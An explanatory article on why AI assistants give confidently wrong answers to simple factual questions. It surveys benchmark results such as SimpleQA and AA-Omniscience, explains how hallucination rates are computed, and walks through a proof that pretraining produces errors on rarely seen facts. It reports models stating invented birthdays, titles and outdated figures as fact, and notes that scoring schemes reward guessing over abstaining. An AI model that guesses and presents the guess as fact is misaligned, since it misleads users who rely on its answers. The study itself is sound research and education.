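# Why AI assistants give confident wrong answers to simple factual questions, and what those errors show about future risk

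## What is a confidently wrong answer?

A chat assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek, is a program that answers typed questions in ordinary language. Each runs on a large language model, whose behaviour depends on billions of numerical settings called parameters. A company has adjusted these parameters using an enormous body of text. Assistants answer many simple factual questions correctly, but they also give false answers that tend to read just like the true ones. People have concluded from these errors that the systems lie, that they are too weak to be dangerous, that their makers cannot control what they learn, or that the errors are themselves a danger. Whether any of these conclusions follows depends on what the errors are and where they come from.

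*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. On 11 May 2025, the researchers asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open-source model, for the birthday of Adam Tauman Kalai, an OpenAI researcher and the paper's first author. The prompt requested a day and month, and only if the model knew them. In three attempts, the model answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three were wrong, because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

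The prompt allowed the model not to give a date, so any date it gave amounted to a claim to know. Even a reader who doesn't know when Kalai was born can tell that at least two of the three dates are wrong, because all three differ. An ordinary user who asks only once sees a single date and has no conflicting answers to compare it with.

Later models did much the same with a different question. In November 2025, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek what "PGGB" stands for (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, 2026). The answers were a piece of statistical jargon, a fund on the New York Stock Exchange and a "Perfect Guard Group Buy", all of them wrong. In *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (October 2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported putting 22 questions to leading assistants every day for ten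 weeks. Many answers were accurate, but some presented outdated information as current.

### The terms

The birthday question is a factual lookup, meaning a question with one short, checkable answer, such as a date, a name or a figure. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) introduced SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 such questions. A typical one is who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). Each question must be worded so that it has only one right answer. "Where did Barack and Michelle Obama meet?" could be answered with a city or a law firm, so it would have to specify which. SimpleQA also excludes questions whose answers change over time. Ordinary users do ask such questions, for example who the prime minister is or what the rate of a benefit is, and the right answer may be different next year.

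A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model gives as if it were true. The wrong birthday "3 July" is an example, but a string of gibberish would not be, because nobody would take it for a birthday. Some researchers use the word only for statements with no basis in the training text or the prompt, and the consumer group Which? reports outdated facts separately from hallucinations. Under the broader definition given first, an old figure stated as current is also a hallucination.

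Models first acquire facts in pretraining, when they learn to predict a very large body of text. Pretraining raises the probability that a model will follow "The capital of France is" with "Paris". According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), the text has no labels for true and false, and the model gets only examples of fluent writing. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. Given "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will continue with some date, because a date usually follows those words. In the later stages, called post-training, examples, ratings and rewards turn the base model into an assistant. A base model might follow a quiz question with another quiz question, whereas an assistant would answer the question.

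Stored knowledge is what a model can state from its own parameters, without looking anything up. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tests for it by asking a model short questions without giving it tools. One of the paper's examples asks which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. A model that answers "Oasis" without tools has drawn on stored knowledge.

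Abstention means declining to answer or saying "I don't know". SimpleQA grades such replies as "not attempted", separate from "correct" and "incorrect". A hedged answer, however, can still be graded incorrect. For example, one sample question asks which Dutch player scored from open play against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The correct answer is Wout Weghorst, but a reply that names him and adds that van Dijk may also have scored counts as incorrect.

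Calibration is the match between confidence and accuracy. When a calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a set of answers, 70% of them are right. The usual comparison is with a weather forecaster, who is calibrated at that level if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she forecast a 70% chance of rain, even though the other three are dry.

Wei and colleagues measured language models' confidence in two ways. They asked the model to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. If a model is calibrated, the answers it gives at 75% confidence are right 75% of the time. They also asked the same question 100 times and took the frequency of the most common answer as the model's confidence in it. If the most common answer appears in 40 of 100 replies, a calibrated model should be right on about 40% of such questions. By this second measure, DeepSeek-V3's three different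 dates in three attempts suggest very low confidence, though three attempts give only a rough estimate.

In "confidently wrong", "confidently" describes how an answer is worded, which may not match the probabilities the model assigns. A model can also be well calibrated without being accurate. If it spread its guesses about birthdays evenly over the year and gave each one a confidence of 1 in 365, it would be perfectly calibrated but almost always wrong.

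### From the question to the reply

Andy Burnham has been prime minister of the United Kingdom since July 2026. When asked on 15 September who held the post, DeepSeek's assistant still named Keir Starmer, according to TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the Full Fact study.

On the first, everything comes from stored knowledge. The app adds the company's standing instructions to the user's question and cuts the whole text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. From these the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, usually with some element of chance, adds it to the text and runs the model again, so that the reply grows piece by piece. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the steps:

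p(w₁ w₂ … wₙ) = p(w₁) × p(w₂ | w₁) × … × p(wₙ | w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Here p(w₂ | w₁) is the probability of the second token given the first. Suppose, for illustration, that "Keir" has a probability of 0.9 and that "Starmer", after "Keir", has a probability of 0.99. The full name then has a probability of about 0.89, so about nine in ten runs will produce it. For Kalai's birthday, "03" might have a probability of 0.05 and "07", after "03", a probability of 0.1. That date then has a probability of 0.005, or one in 200, so the next run will very likely produce a different one. In both cases the user sees a short, clean answer without its probability.

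If a model's training text ended before July 2026, it would have described Starmer as prime minister many times, but never Burnham. Many current assistants also generate working text, called thinking, before the visible reply. This is the same procedure run for longer, and on its own it adds no new information about who holds the office.

The second route is a web search. The model first writes a search query, such as "UK prime minister September 2026". The software copies passages from the pages the search engine returns into the model's input, and the model writes its reply token by token as before, with the passages as part of the text it continues. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 questions drawn from BBC reporting of the same day, which is too recent for any model to have stored. To answer such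 a question correctly, an assistant has to run a search, find a current page and report the fact accurately, and any of these steps can fail.

An assistant's answer can also change when the web changes. In a separate trial, Full Fact asked assistants about false claims then circulating online. Some that had answered wrongly gave corrected answers days later, often citing the charity's own fact checks. This was most likely because the search results had changed, rather than the models.

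### Six kinds of error

The faults behind wrong answers differ a good deal. One example of each:

- The model never learned the fact. Kalai's birthday is the probable case, since the training text may well not contain it.
- The model learned the fact but did not recall it. Calderon and colleagues describe a model that can name the Boardwalk club as the place of Oasis's first gig and yet fails when the question runs the other way, from the club to the band.
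- The fact has gone out of date. In some replies Gemini and Claude gave a weekly asylum support rate of £8.86, which £9.95 had replaced in June 2025, as TRT Haber reported.
- The model misread a source. Full Fact asked how many migrants reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. On 4 August Gemini took the running total of 14,526, subtracted July's 2,316 and gave 12,210. The subtraction is right, but the total ran to 1 August, so the result included a day that did not belong in it.
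- The model repeated a common misconception. Which? found Microsoft's Copilot stating that passengers are always entitled to a full refund when a flight is cancelled or delayed. They are not. This looks like a folk rule picked up from ordinary writing, although the answer alone cannot settle where it came from.
- The model represents the task badly. Asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 gave 2 or 3 in ten separate trials run by Kalai and colleagues, and other assistants went as high as 7. There is one.

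A wrong answer rarely shows which fault produced it. The prime minister error could come from old training text or from an old web page. Calderon and colleagues point out that a right-or-wrong score cannot separate a fact the model never learned, which calls for more training text or a larger model, from one it failed to recall, which calls for better post-training.

### When an error counts as evidence

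The same difficulty affects the larger conclusions. Someone who takes a wrong birthday as proof of lying, or of feebleness, has noticed that the error fits the hypothesis. It may fit the rival hypothesis equally well. An error is evidence for one hypothesis over another only if the first makes the error more likely than the second does. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of an observation, puts this in numbers:

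odds after the error = odds before it × p(error | hypothesis A) / p(error | hypothesis B)

Suppose a model gives a wrong date for Kalai's birthday. It might have the date stored and always give a false one on purpose, or it might have no date stored and pick one at random. A wrong date is certain if the model is lying and has a probability of 364/365 if it is guessing. One wrong date therefore favors lying over guessing by a factor of only 1.003, and three in a row favor it by about 1.008. After three wrong dates, a reader who began by giving each explanation a 50% chance should put lying at 50.2%, so the errors are consistent with lying but barely support it.

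The specific wrong answer a model gives can be much better evidence of the cause than the fact that it was wrong. TRT Haber reported that when Full Fact asked in what year England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2022 on some days. The right answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship, which they had also won in 2022. Suppose that a model with no record of these wins would pick evenly among twenty plausible years, and that a model whose record stops before the summer of 2025 would answer 2022 nine times in ten. The answer 2022 is then 18 times as likely from the model with the outdated record. If both explanations seemed equally likely beforehand, that answer raises the probability of an outdated record to about 95%. Knowing only that the answer was wrong would hardly change the odds, because both models would be wrong nearly every time.

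Calculations like these have two limits. First, the ratio compares only the hypotheses someone has thought to include. The same football models gave 2025 on other days. Neither a blank record nor a stale one would lead anyone to expect that answer, but a model that searched the web only on some days could easily produce it. Second, repeated errors are weaker evidence than they seem, because the ratios for separate errors can be multiplied only when the errors are independent. Seventy daily answers that all rest on one old figure are much closer to a single observation than to seventy.

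## How often are assistants wrong about simple facts, and is the rate falling?

To measure how often a model errs, testers need thousands of separate questions with known answers. They also need to turn web search off, because otherwise they measure the search engine along with the model. In the most recent results from such a test, leading models of 2026 answered between about 5% and 37% of the questions wrong. The share has fallen unevenly since late 2025, because some models have more facts stored and others decline to answer more often when they lack the fact. These percentages don't apply to everyday questions, because the testers picked questions that models find hard.

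### Tests without web search

SimpleQA, a question set that Wei and colleagues released in 2024, was designed to be hard. It included a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's own models was wrong. GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main model, answered 38% of the questions correctly and 61% wrongly, and declined the remaining 1%. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered fewer correctly (29%) but also far fewer wrongly (36%), because it declined 35%. Newer models have since outperformed both, but later tests have repeatedly shown the same contrast between models that almost always answer and models that often decline.

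SimpleQA also had mistakes of its own. Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, threw out near-duplicate questions, corrected wrong reference answers and evened out the mix of topics, which left 1,000 questions. They ranked models by an F-score, a kind of average of two shares: correct answers among all questions, and correct answers among the questions the model attempted. It comes to

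F = 2 × correct / (all questions + attempted questions)

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with 55.6 out of 100. This scoring method still rewards guessing, because one more attempt raises the score on average whenever the chance of being right is more than half the current score. A model at 55.6 therefore gains from a guess with only a 28% chance of being right.

AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, takes off a point for every wrong answer instead. At its launch in November 2025, it had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in law, health, business, software and the academic disciplines. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes how a program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources, then revised or dropped the ambiguous ones. For example, "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" became a question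 about a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The questions are simple in form, but probably only a specialist would know the answers.

One question asks for the higher heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer is 24.8. A reply of "25" counts as partly correct, "28.0" counts as incorrect, and a reply that the model is not certain of the value counts as not attempted. A second model grades the replies, and it can be strict. For example, it marks "1.5" as incorrect when the reference answer is software version 1.5.0.

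The models under test have no tools or source text. They are told to reply with just the answer, but also that admitting they don't know is better than answering incorrectly, so a wrong answer can't be blamed on a prompt that demanded a guess.

Let c be the number of correct answers, p the partly correct ones, i the incorrect ones and a the abstentions. N is the total of all four. Artificial Analysis reports three measures:

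accuracy = c / N

hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)

net score = 100 × (c − i) / N

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so it measures how often the model answers when it would have done better to decline. The net score runs from −100 to 100. A model scores 0 if it gives as many wrong answers as right ones, or if it declines every question. At launch, only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question would have ranked fourth. The highest score was 4.8, by Claude 4.1 Opus.

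### Two models from April 2026

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Artificial Analysis measured the model's accuracy at 57%, the highest it had measured until then, and its hallucination rate at 86% (*OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the new leading AI model*, 2026). On 24 April, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard gave the model a net score of 20.

GPT-5.5 answered 57% of the questions correctly. Its net score, the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, was 20, so it answered 37% incorrectly. It gave a partial answer or none to the other 6%. The 37 wrong answers per 100 questions are 86% of the 43 it did not get right. Reading that 86% as the share of all its answers that were false would more than double the error rate.

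For Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released the same month, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 4.7* (2026) gives a net score of 26 and a hallucination rate of 36%. *GPT-5.5 Outperforms, Hallucinates*, a news analysis, has the second figure as 36.18%. These two numbers are enough to work out the rest. If c and i now stand for percentages of all questions, then

c − i = 26

i = 0.36 × (100 − c)

which gives about 46% right and 20% wrong. Opus 4.7 thus had fewer of the facts than GPT-5.5, but it erred only about half as often.

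Someone who has just received an answer may want to know what share of attempted answers are wrong. Opus 4.7 attempted 70% of the questions and got about 28% of those wrong. For GPT-5.5 the share is between 37% and 39%, depending on how many of those last 6 questions it declined. GPT-5.5 still does worse by this measure, but the gap is much smaller than 36% against 86% suggests.

Which of the two models did better overall depends on how heavily wrong answers are penalized. The net score adds one point for each right answer and subtracts one for each wrong answer, which puts Opus 4.7 ahead. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might subtract only half a point, and GPT-5.5 would then lead by 38.5 to about 36. The two would tie at a penalty of roughly two thirds of a point. A full point is surely too lenient for questions about drug doses, though even half a point may be too harsh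 for a pub quiz. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro beat both models with either a half-point or a full-point penalty, with about 55% right and 22% wrong.

### Why published rates run from 1% to over 90%

Hallucination rates on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* have ranged from 1% to 91%. The 1% rate was the lowest on the leaderboard on 5 September 2026 and came from MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model. TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* reported the 91% rate for a Google model that it also described as among the most capable.

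The hallucination rate is calculated only over the questions a model did not answer correctly, so MiniCPM5-1B cannot have reached 1% by knowing the answers. It must have declined, or only partly answered, nearly all of those questions. A program that always printed "I don't know" would score 0%. Gemini 3 Flash's 91% doesn't measure its knowledge either. A model with that rate that answered 55% of the questions correctly would be wrong on 41% of all the questions.

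A low hallucination rate can be misleading. Claude 4.5 Haiku had the lowest rate at the launch, 26%, but it answered only 16% of questions correctly. The 26% applies to the remaining 84%, so it answered about 22% of all questions wrongly, more than it got right. Jackson and colleagues still classed it among the more reliable models and thought it might suit systems that pass questions on to a search tool. That makes sense if the search tool handles the questions the model declines. The model is less suitable for a user who relies on its answers without search.

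The error rate depends on the choice of questions as much as on the denominator. Artificial Analysis tried each draft question for AA-Omniscience on models from several companies to make sure the final set was hard enough. That difficulty makes the test good for telling strong models apart, but a poor guide to how often an assistant gets the capital of France wrong. Full Fact used questions closer to what the public asks and found many of the answers accurate. The questions in AA-Omniscience are also all in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, so the error rate for a question about Indonesian tax law could well be higher.

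Even within the test, the leading model varies by subject, which an average over all 42 topics does not show. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 led in business, and Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, led in health and science.

Developers often count something else again. Unlike the answer to a factual lookup, an ordinary reply may contain a dozen factual claims. A tester can count the share of claims that are wrong or the share of replies with at least one wrong claim, and the second number climbs quickly with length. If a reply makes ten independent claims and each has a 3% chance of being wrong, the chance that the reply contains an error is

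1 − 0.97¹⁰ ≈ 26%

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety and testing document released with the model, reports error rates for both individual claims and whole responses. OpenAI staff took prompts typical of ChatGPT's real traffic, left web browsing on and used another model to check the factual claims. For o3, OpenAI's previous reasoning model, 12.7% of claims contained an error and 22% of responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5 with thinking turned on, the figures were 4.5% and 4.8%. The claim rates include minor errors while the response rates count only major ones, so the gap between each model's two rates would be wider if both used the same standard.

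On SimpleQA, with browsing off, the same GPT-5 model gave wrong answers to about 40% of the questions. Someone could therefore truthfully quote its error rate as either about 5% or about 40%, depending on the test. The lower figure is closer to what users experienced in practice, but it comes from the company that sells the product, and outsiders cannot rerun a test on private conversations. They can rerun SimpleQA because its questions are public, but this also means the questions and answers can end up in later training text.

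### Larger models and reasoning models

In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (*Nature*, 2024), Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues compared successive models of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on sums, anagrams, geography and other tasks with checkable answers. The larger models with more post-training got more answers right. But where the early models had often evaded a hard question or produced something irrelevant, the later ones tended to give a plausible wrong answer, and they still failed on some items that people considered easy. These findings challenged the usual expectation before 2025 that errors would shrink as models grew. The newest model in the study was GPT-4, so the results describe the assistants of 2023.

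Results from the AA-Omniscience launch two years later partly support this. Among models whose parameters are public, Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rose clearly with size, while the hallucination rate did not consistently fall. According to Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Meta's older Llama 3.1 405B had a better net score than larger versions of Kimi K2 because its hallucination rate was 51%, one of the lowest at the time. General ability was not a reliable guide either, since MiniMax M2 did well on the company's index of overall intelligence but badly on AA-Omniscience. Larger models seem to store more knowledge, but their readiness to decline a question must come from some other aspect of training.

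In April 2025, OpenAI published a system card for o3 and o4-mini, two reasoning models, which generate working text before they reply. On PersonQA, OpenAI's in-house set of questions about public figures, o3 answered 59% correctly and 33% wrongly, and the smaller o4-mini answered 36% correctly and 48% wrongly. The older o1 had answered 47% correctly and 16% wrongly. Many people read these results as proof that reasoning makes models hallucinate more.

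The numbers don't support that reading, because o1 was a reasoning model too. OpenAI's explanation was that o3 makes more claims overall, and so makes more true ones and more false ones. If both percentages are shares of all the questions, as they appear to be, o1 gave neither a right nor a wrong answer to about 37% of them, and o3 to about 8%. Most of the added errors would then come from questions that o1 had declined to answer. OpenAI said at the time that it did not know the cause and that more research was needed.

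OpenAI's next small reasoning model, gpt-5-thinking-mini, gave about a third as many wrong answers on SimpleQA as o4-mini, according to the company's paper *Why language models hallucinate*. The older model answered 24% of questions correctly and 75% wrongly, and declined 1%. The newer one answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and declined 52%. A comparison based only on accuracy would therefore rate the newer model slightly worse.

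At the highest settings, more thinking does little for recall. GPT-5.5's accuracy on AA-Omniscience rose from 56% to 57% when testers moved it from its "high" to its "xhigh" setting. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis listed Claude Opus 5 at 60% on its second-highest setting and 61% on its highest. Such small gains are what one would expect if thinking without tools adds no new facts, but these comparisons cover only neighbouring settings, so they don't show what effect the first few seconds of thinking have.

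### Knowing more and declining more

The share of all questions that a model answers wrongly is the product of two numbers:

share wrong = hallucination rate × (1 − accuracy)

The rate of wrong answers can fall because a model has learned more facts or because it declines more of the questions it would get wrong. The table separates these two causes for models tested on the first version of AA-Omniscience. Some entries are calculated from the published accuracy, hallucination rate or net score, so they may be off by a point, and rows may not add up to exactly 100. For Gemini 3 Pro, the net score comes from The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, and the accuracy and hallucination rate come from another news report, *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*.

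| Model and date of the figures | Right (%) | Wrong (%) | Partial or no answer (%) | Hallucination rate (%) | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (high), November 2025 | 39 | 49 | 12 | 81 | −10 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, November 2025 | 36 | 31 | 33 | 48 | 5 |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 54 | 41 | 5 | 88 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, April 2026 | 47 | 33 | 21 | 61 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 46 | 20 | 35 | 36 | 26 |
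| Gemini 3.1 Pro, April 2026 | 55 | 22 | 22 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh), April 2026 | 57 | 37 | 6 | 86 | 20 |
| Claude Opus 5, August 2026 | 61 | 24 | 15 | 62 | 37 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026 | 67 | 24 | 9 | 73 | 43 |

Wrong answers fell from 49% with OpenAI's GPT-5 to 37% with GPT-5.5. The improvement came entirely from greater knowledge, since the hallucination rate went up. If that rate had stayed at 81%, GPT-5.5 would have been wrong on about 35% of the questions.

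By contrast, Artificial Analysis reported no change in accuracy between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but the share of questions the model attempted fell from 82% to 70%. Wrong answers fell by about 13 points, nearly the same as the drop in attempts. Google seems to have made a similar change between Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Accuracy barely changed, while wrong answers fell from 41% to 22%.

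Gains of this second kind can be lost. By Opus 5, Anthropic's accuracy had risen from 46% to 61%, which would have reduced wrong answers to about 14% of questions if the hallucination rate had stayed at Opus 4.7's level. But the hallucination rate rose back to 62%, and Opus 5 answered 24% of the questions wrong, more than Opus 4.7 had. Its net score still rose by 11 points because it gained more right answers than wrong ones.

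Part of that rise may come from how the rate is measured. A model's hallucination rate covers only the questions it missed, and as accuracy rises, the remaining questions are harder and more often faulty. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, they could account for 9% of the questions that a model with 67% accuracy appears to miss, and its answers to those questions would count as hallucinations even if they were true. Artificial Analysis has since corrected some faulty questions but has not published how many there were. Faulty questions alone are unlikely to explain a rise from 36% to 62%.

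Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched AA-Omniscience and two other tests to a newer grading model in August, and reported that most models moved by less than a point on its overall index. The new grader could explain differences of a point or two between the early and late rows of the table, but a fall from 49% to 37% is far too large for it to explain.

GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is missing from the table because it was not among the three most accurate models listed on the leaderboard. Its net score of 44 was the highest at the time. Its accuracy can't have been above 65%, so it was wrong on at most about 21% of the questions, and its hallucination rate was at most about 60%. OpenAI had evidently reduced the guessing seen in GPT-5.5.

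### The standings in November 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the question set with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions instead of 6,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become so easy that they no longer separated models. It also added new questions and fixed ones that were ambiguous or wrong. Scores from the two versions are not directly comparable, because a model's score can change even if the model doesn't. Most models scored lower on the new set, but Claude Fable 5.1's net score rose slightly, from 43 to 46, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points can't convert one scale into the other.

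Scores within version 1.1 can be compared with each other, and they show how far the leading companies' models have diverged. On 1 November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, but its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon's net score and its hallucination rate of 11% imply that it answered about 59% right and 5% wrong.

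That is a large improvement from a year earlier, when the leading model was wrong on 31% of the questions. The new question set probably doesn't explain the improvement, because it lowered most models' scores. But not every leading model has made this progress. Fable 5.1 answers more questions correctly than Gemini 4 Carbon but also gives more than four times as many wrong answers. Both models were given the same questions and the same instruction to admit when they don't know.

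Gemini 4 Argon, another Google model, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It was not in the top three by net score, so its net score was at most 46. Together, these figures mean that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly and declined, or only partly answered, about half or more.

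## Why does training on true text produce false answers?

Every assistant starts out as a base model, and base models tend to fill gaps in their knowledge with plausible inventions. Training text from the web contains many mistakes, but in September 2025 Kalai and colleagues proved that a base model should be expected to produce false statements even if every sentence it learned from were true. Some facts follow no pattern, and a model that imitates text well will make statements about them more often than it knows the facts.

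The paper's example is the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, *Probabilistic and on-line methods in machine learning* (Carnegie Mellon, 2001). Without web search, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Llama each gave a different wrong title. ChatGPT dated the dissertation to 2002 at Carnegie Mellon, DeepSeek to 2005 at Harvard and Llama to 2007 at MIT. Every reply had the right form, with a credible title, a famous university and a year. A model can learn that form from thousands of other dissertations, but it can't work out Kalai's title from them.

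### From writing statements to classifying them

The proof by Kalai and colleagues compares writing true statements with telling true statements from false ones. It shows that a language model can always sort true statements from false ones in a crude way, and that its errors in sorting set a minimum for its errors in writing.

The plausible statements of a given kind can be split into a set V of valid statements and a set E of errors. The model gives each statement x a probability p̂(x). Its error rate, err, is the total probability it gives to statements in E, which is the share of false statements in what it would write. The training text comes from a source with its own probabilities, p(x), and this source is assumed to contain no false statements.

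Now imagine a test. Half of its items are true statements from the same source as the training text, and the other half are errors picked at random. To classify an item with the language model, look up p̂(x) and label the statement valid if

p̂(x) > 1 / |E|

where |E| is the number of possible errors. This cut-off is the probability that each error would have if the model spread all its probability evenly over the errors. The misclassification rate, err_iiv (for "is it valid"), is the share of items that get the wrong label. Corollary 1 of the paper relates the two rates:

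err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V| / |E| − δ

The second term on the right, |V| / |E|, is the number of valid statements divided by the number of errors. It is small for birthdays, because each person has one right date and 364 wrong ones. The last term, δ, measures calibration in a weak sense. If A is the set of statements above the cut-off, then

δ = | p̂(A) − p(A) |

so δ is zero when the model gives those statements, taken together, the same probability as the source does.

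The classifier can err by accepting a false statement or rejecting a true one. Each false statement makes up 1 / (2|E|) of the test, and the classifier accepts it only if the model's probability of writing it is above 1 / |E|. The false statements the classifier accepts are therefore at least twice as common in the model's writing as in the test.

Suppose rejected true statements make up 20% of the source, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, the model also gives 20% of its probability to statements below the cut-off. The true ones can account for very little of that 20%, because there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1 / |E|. Nearly all of it must therefore go to false statements.

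The bound can be close to the actual error rate. Suppose the source mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, but the model's training sample covers only 800 of them. For the other 200, the model has only the names. If it imitates the source well, 20% of its statements will pair one of those names with a random date. The classifier rejects the true statements about these people, which are 10% of the test, so the corollary gives a minimum error rate of 2 × 0.1 − 0.003 = 0.197. The actual rate is 0.2 × 364/365, or about 0.199.

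According to this argument, any method of fitting a model to the distribution of text would lead to false answers, whatever the design of the neural network. People sometimes blame hallucination on autocomplete, because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" is committed to finishing the sentence. But the argument also applies to models that don't produce one word at a time.

### Why pretraining keeps the calibration term small

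The bound permits an error rate of zero if δ is large enough. In the birthday case, a model would make no errors if it output "I don't know" in place of the 200 missing dates, or if it produced only the 800 birthdays in its sample. Either model would put all its probability on statements above the cut-off, where the source puts only 80%, so δ would be 0.2 and the bound would fall just below zero.

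Pretraining penalizes both of these error-free models. It adjusts the parameters to reduce the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of −log p̂(x) over the training text. The loss is large when a model gives a low probability to something that occurs in the text, and infinite when it gives zero probability. Both models give zero probability to the true statements about the 200 people, which make up a fifth of the source.

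The paper has a more general argument. Suppose a model puts 90% of its probability above the cut-off and the source only 80%. Multiply all the probabilities above the cut-off by a number s slightly less than 1, then rescale everything so that the total is 1 again. The loss goes down. At s = 1 the slope of the loss, ignoring its sign, is exactly δ:

δ = | dL / ds |

So as long as δ is above zero, a simple change to the model would reduce the loss, and training should produce that change if the model is flexible enough. OpenAI's measurements are consistent with this. The base version of GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and it became less so after reinforcement learning, a form of post-training that rewards good answers.

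A small δ is a modest requirement. A model that gave every statement the same probability would meet it perfectly without distinguishing true statements from false ones. The result is stronger because the proof requires so little of pretraining.

### Facts that appear only once

The misclassification rate depends on the kind of statement. Spelling follows rules, so a model that has seen enough text can tell "Greetings" from "Greatings", but birthdays follow no rules. Kalai and colleagues call a fact arbitrary when a question has one right answer, chance alone determined that answer, and the answers to other questions give no hint of it.

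If such a question never came up in training, the classifier can do no better than chance. Suppose it accepts k of the 365 possible dates. It then rejects the right date with probability 1 − k/365 and accepts, on average, a share k/365 of the wrong ones. True and false statements carry equal weight in the test, so the expected misclassification rate is one half, whatever k is. Doubling this rate gives one, so the base model's error rate is at least roughly the probability that a question requires a fact missing from training.

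Nobody can list the facts that a training text leaves out, but we can estimate their share with a method that Alan Turing devised and I. J. Good published in a 1953 paper on species counts. If a naturalist catches 100 butterflies and 20 of them belong to species caught only once, the chance that the next butterfly belongs to a new species is about 20%. With 10,000 samples, this Good-Turing estimate is within about 6 percentage points of the true value at least 99% of the time, a known guarantee that Kalai and colleagues use in their proof.

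*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), an earlier paper by Kalai and Santosh Vempala, first applied the estimate to language models. The 2025 paper extends it to models that answer questions and may abstain. There the singleton rate, sr, is the share of training examples whose question gets an answer exactly once in the whole training text. Theorem 2 then holds with at least 99% probability for N training examples:

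err ≥ sr − 2 / |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) / √N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions. The 2 is the number of valid replies to each question, the right answer and "I don't know". The third term accounts for random variation in which examples end up in the training text.

For birthdays, take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates per person and 100 million training examples. The natural logarithm of 100 million is 18.42 and its square root is 10,000, so

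2 / 364 ≈ 0.0055

(35 + 6 × 18.42) / 10,000 ≈ 0.0146

err ≥ 0.2000 − 0.0055 − 0.0146 − δ ≈ 0.180 − δ

A well-calibrated base model would thus get at least about 18% of birthdays wrong. With only 10,000 examples, the third term grows to 0.90 and the bound falls to −0.71, so it doesn't imply that the model will make any errors. At this singleton rate, the bound rises above zero only at roughly 330,000 examples.

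The true minimum can't be much higher than 18%, because the second half of the theorem describes a calibrated model whose error rate is at most about 20.1% with 100 million examples. This model memorizes every answer it has seen, abstains as often as the source does, and otherwise picks a date at random. It also shows why adding "I don't know" to the training text doesn't eliminate the errors. The model learns how often people say it, but still guesses the rest of the time.

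In the theorem, facts mentioned only once (singletons) help to estimate the share of facts missing from the training text. The memorizing model gets every singleton right and errs only on the missing facts. Real models fail to retain some singletons, so they should do worse than that. The singleton rate is a share of mentions, not of people. If 100 examples consist of Einstein's birthday 80 times and 20 other birthdays once each, the singleton rate is 20%, although 20 of the 21 people are singletons. The bound applies when questions come up as often as they do in the training text, so users who mostly ask about obscure people should expect more errors.

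Several of the theorem's assumptions make the bound cautious. Real text contains falsehoods, a fact can be worded in many ways, and users' questions differ from those in the training text, all of which should add errors. Other assumptions could make the bound misleading. Many facts that look arbitrary have a partial pattern, which a model can use to beat chance. A person's first name, for example, is some guide to their nationality. The theorem also assumes that training examples are independent draws, but websites copy from each other. An obituary that three sites reprint would not count as a singleton, even though only one person wrote down the date.

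### Testing the link between rare facts and errors

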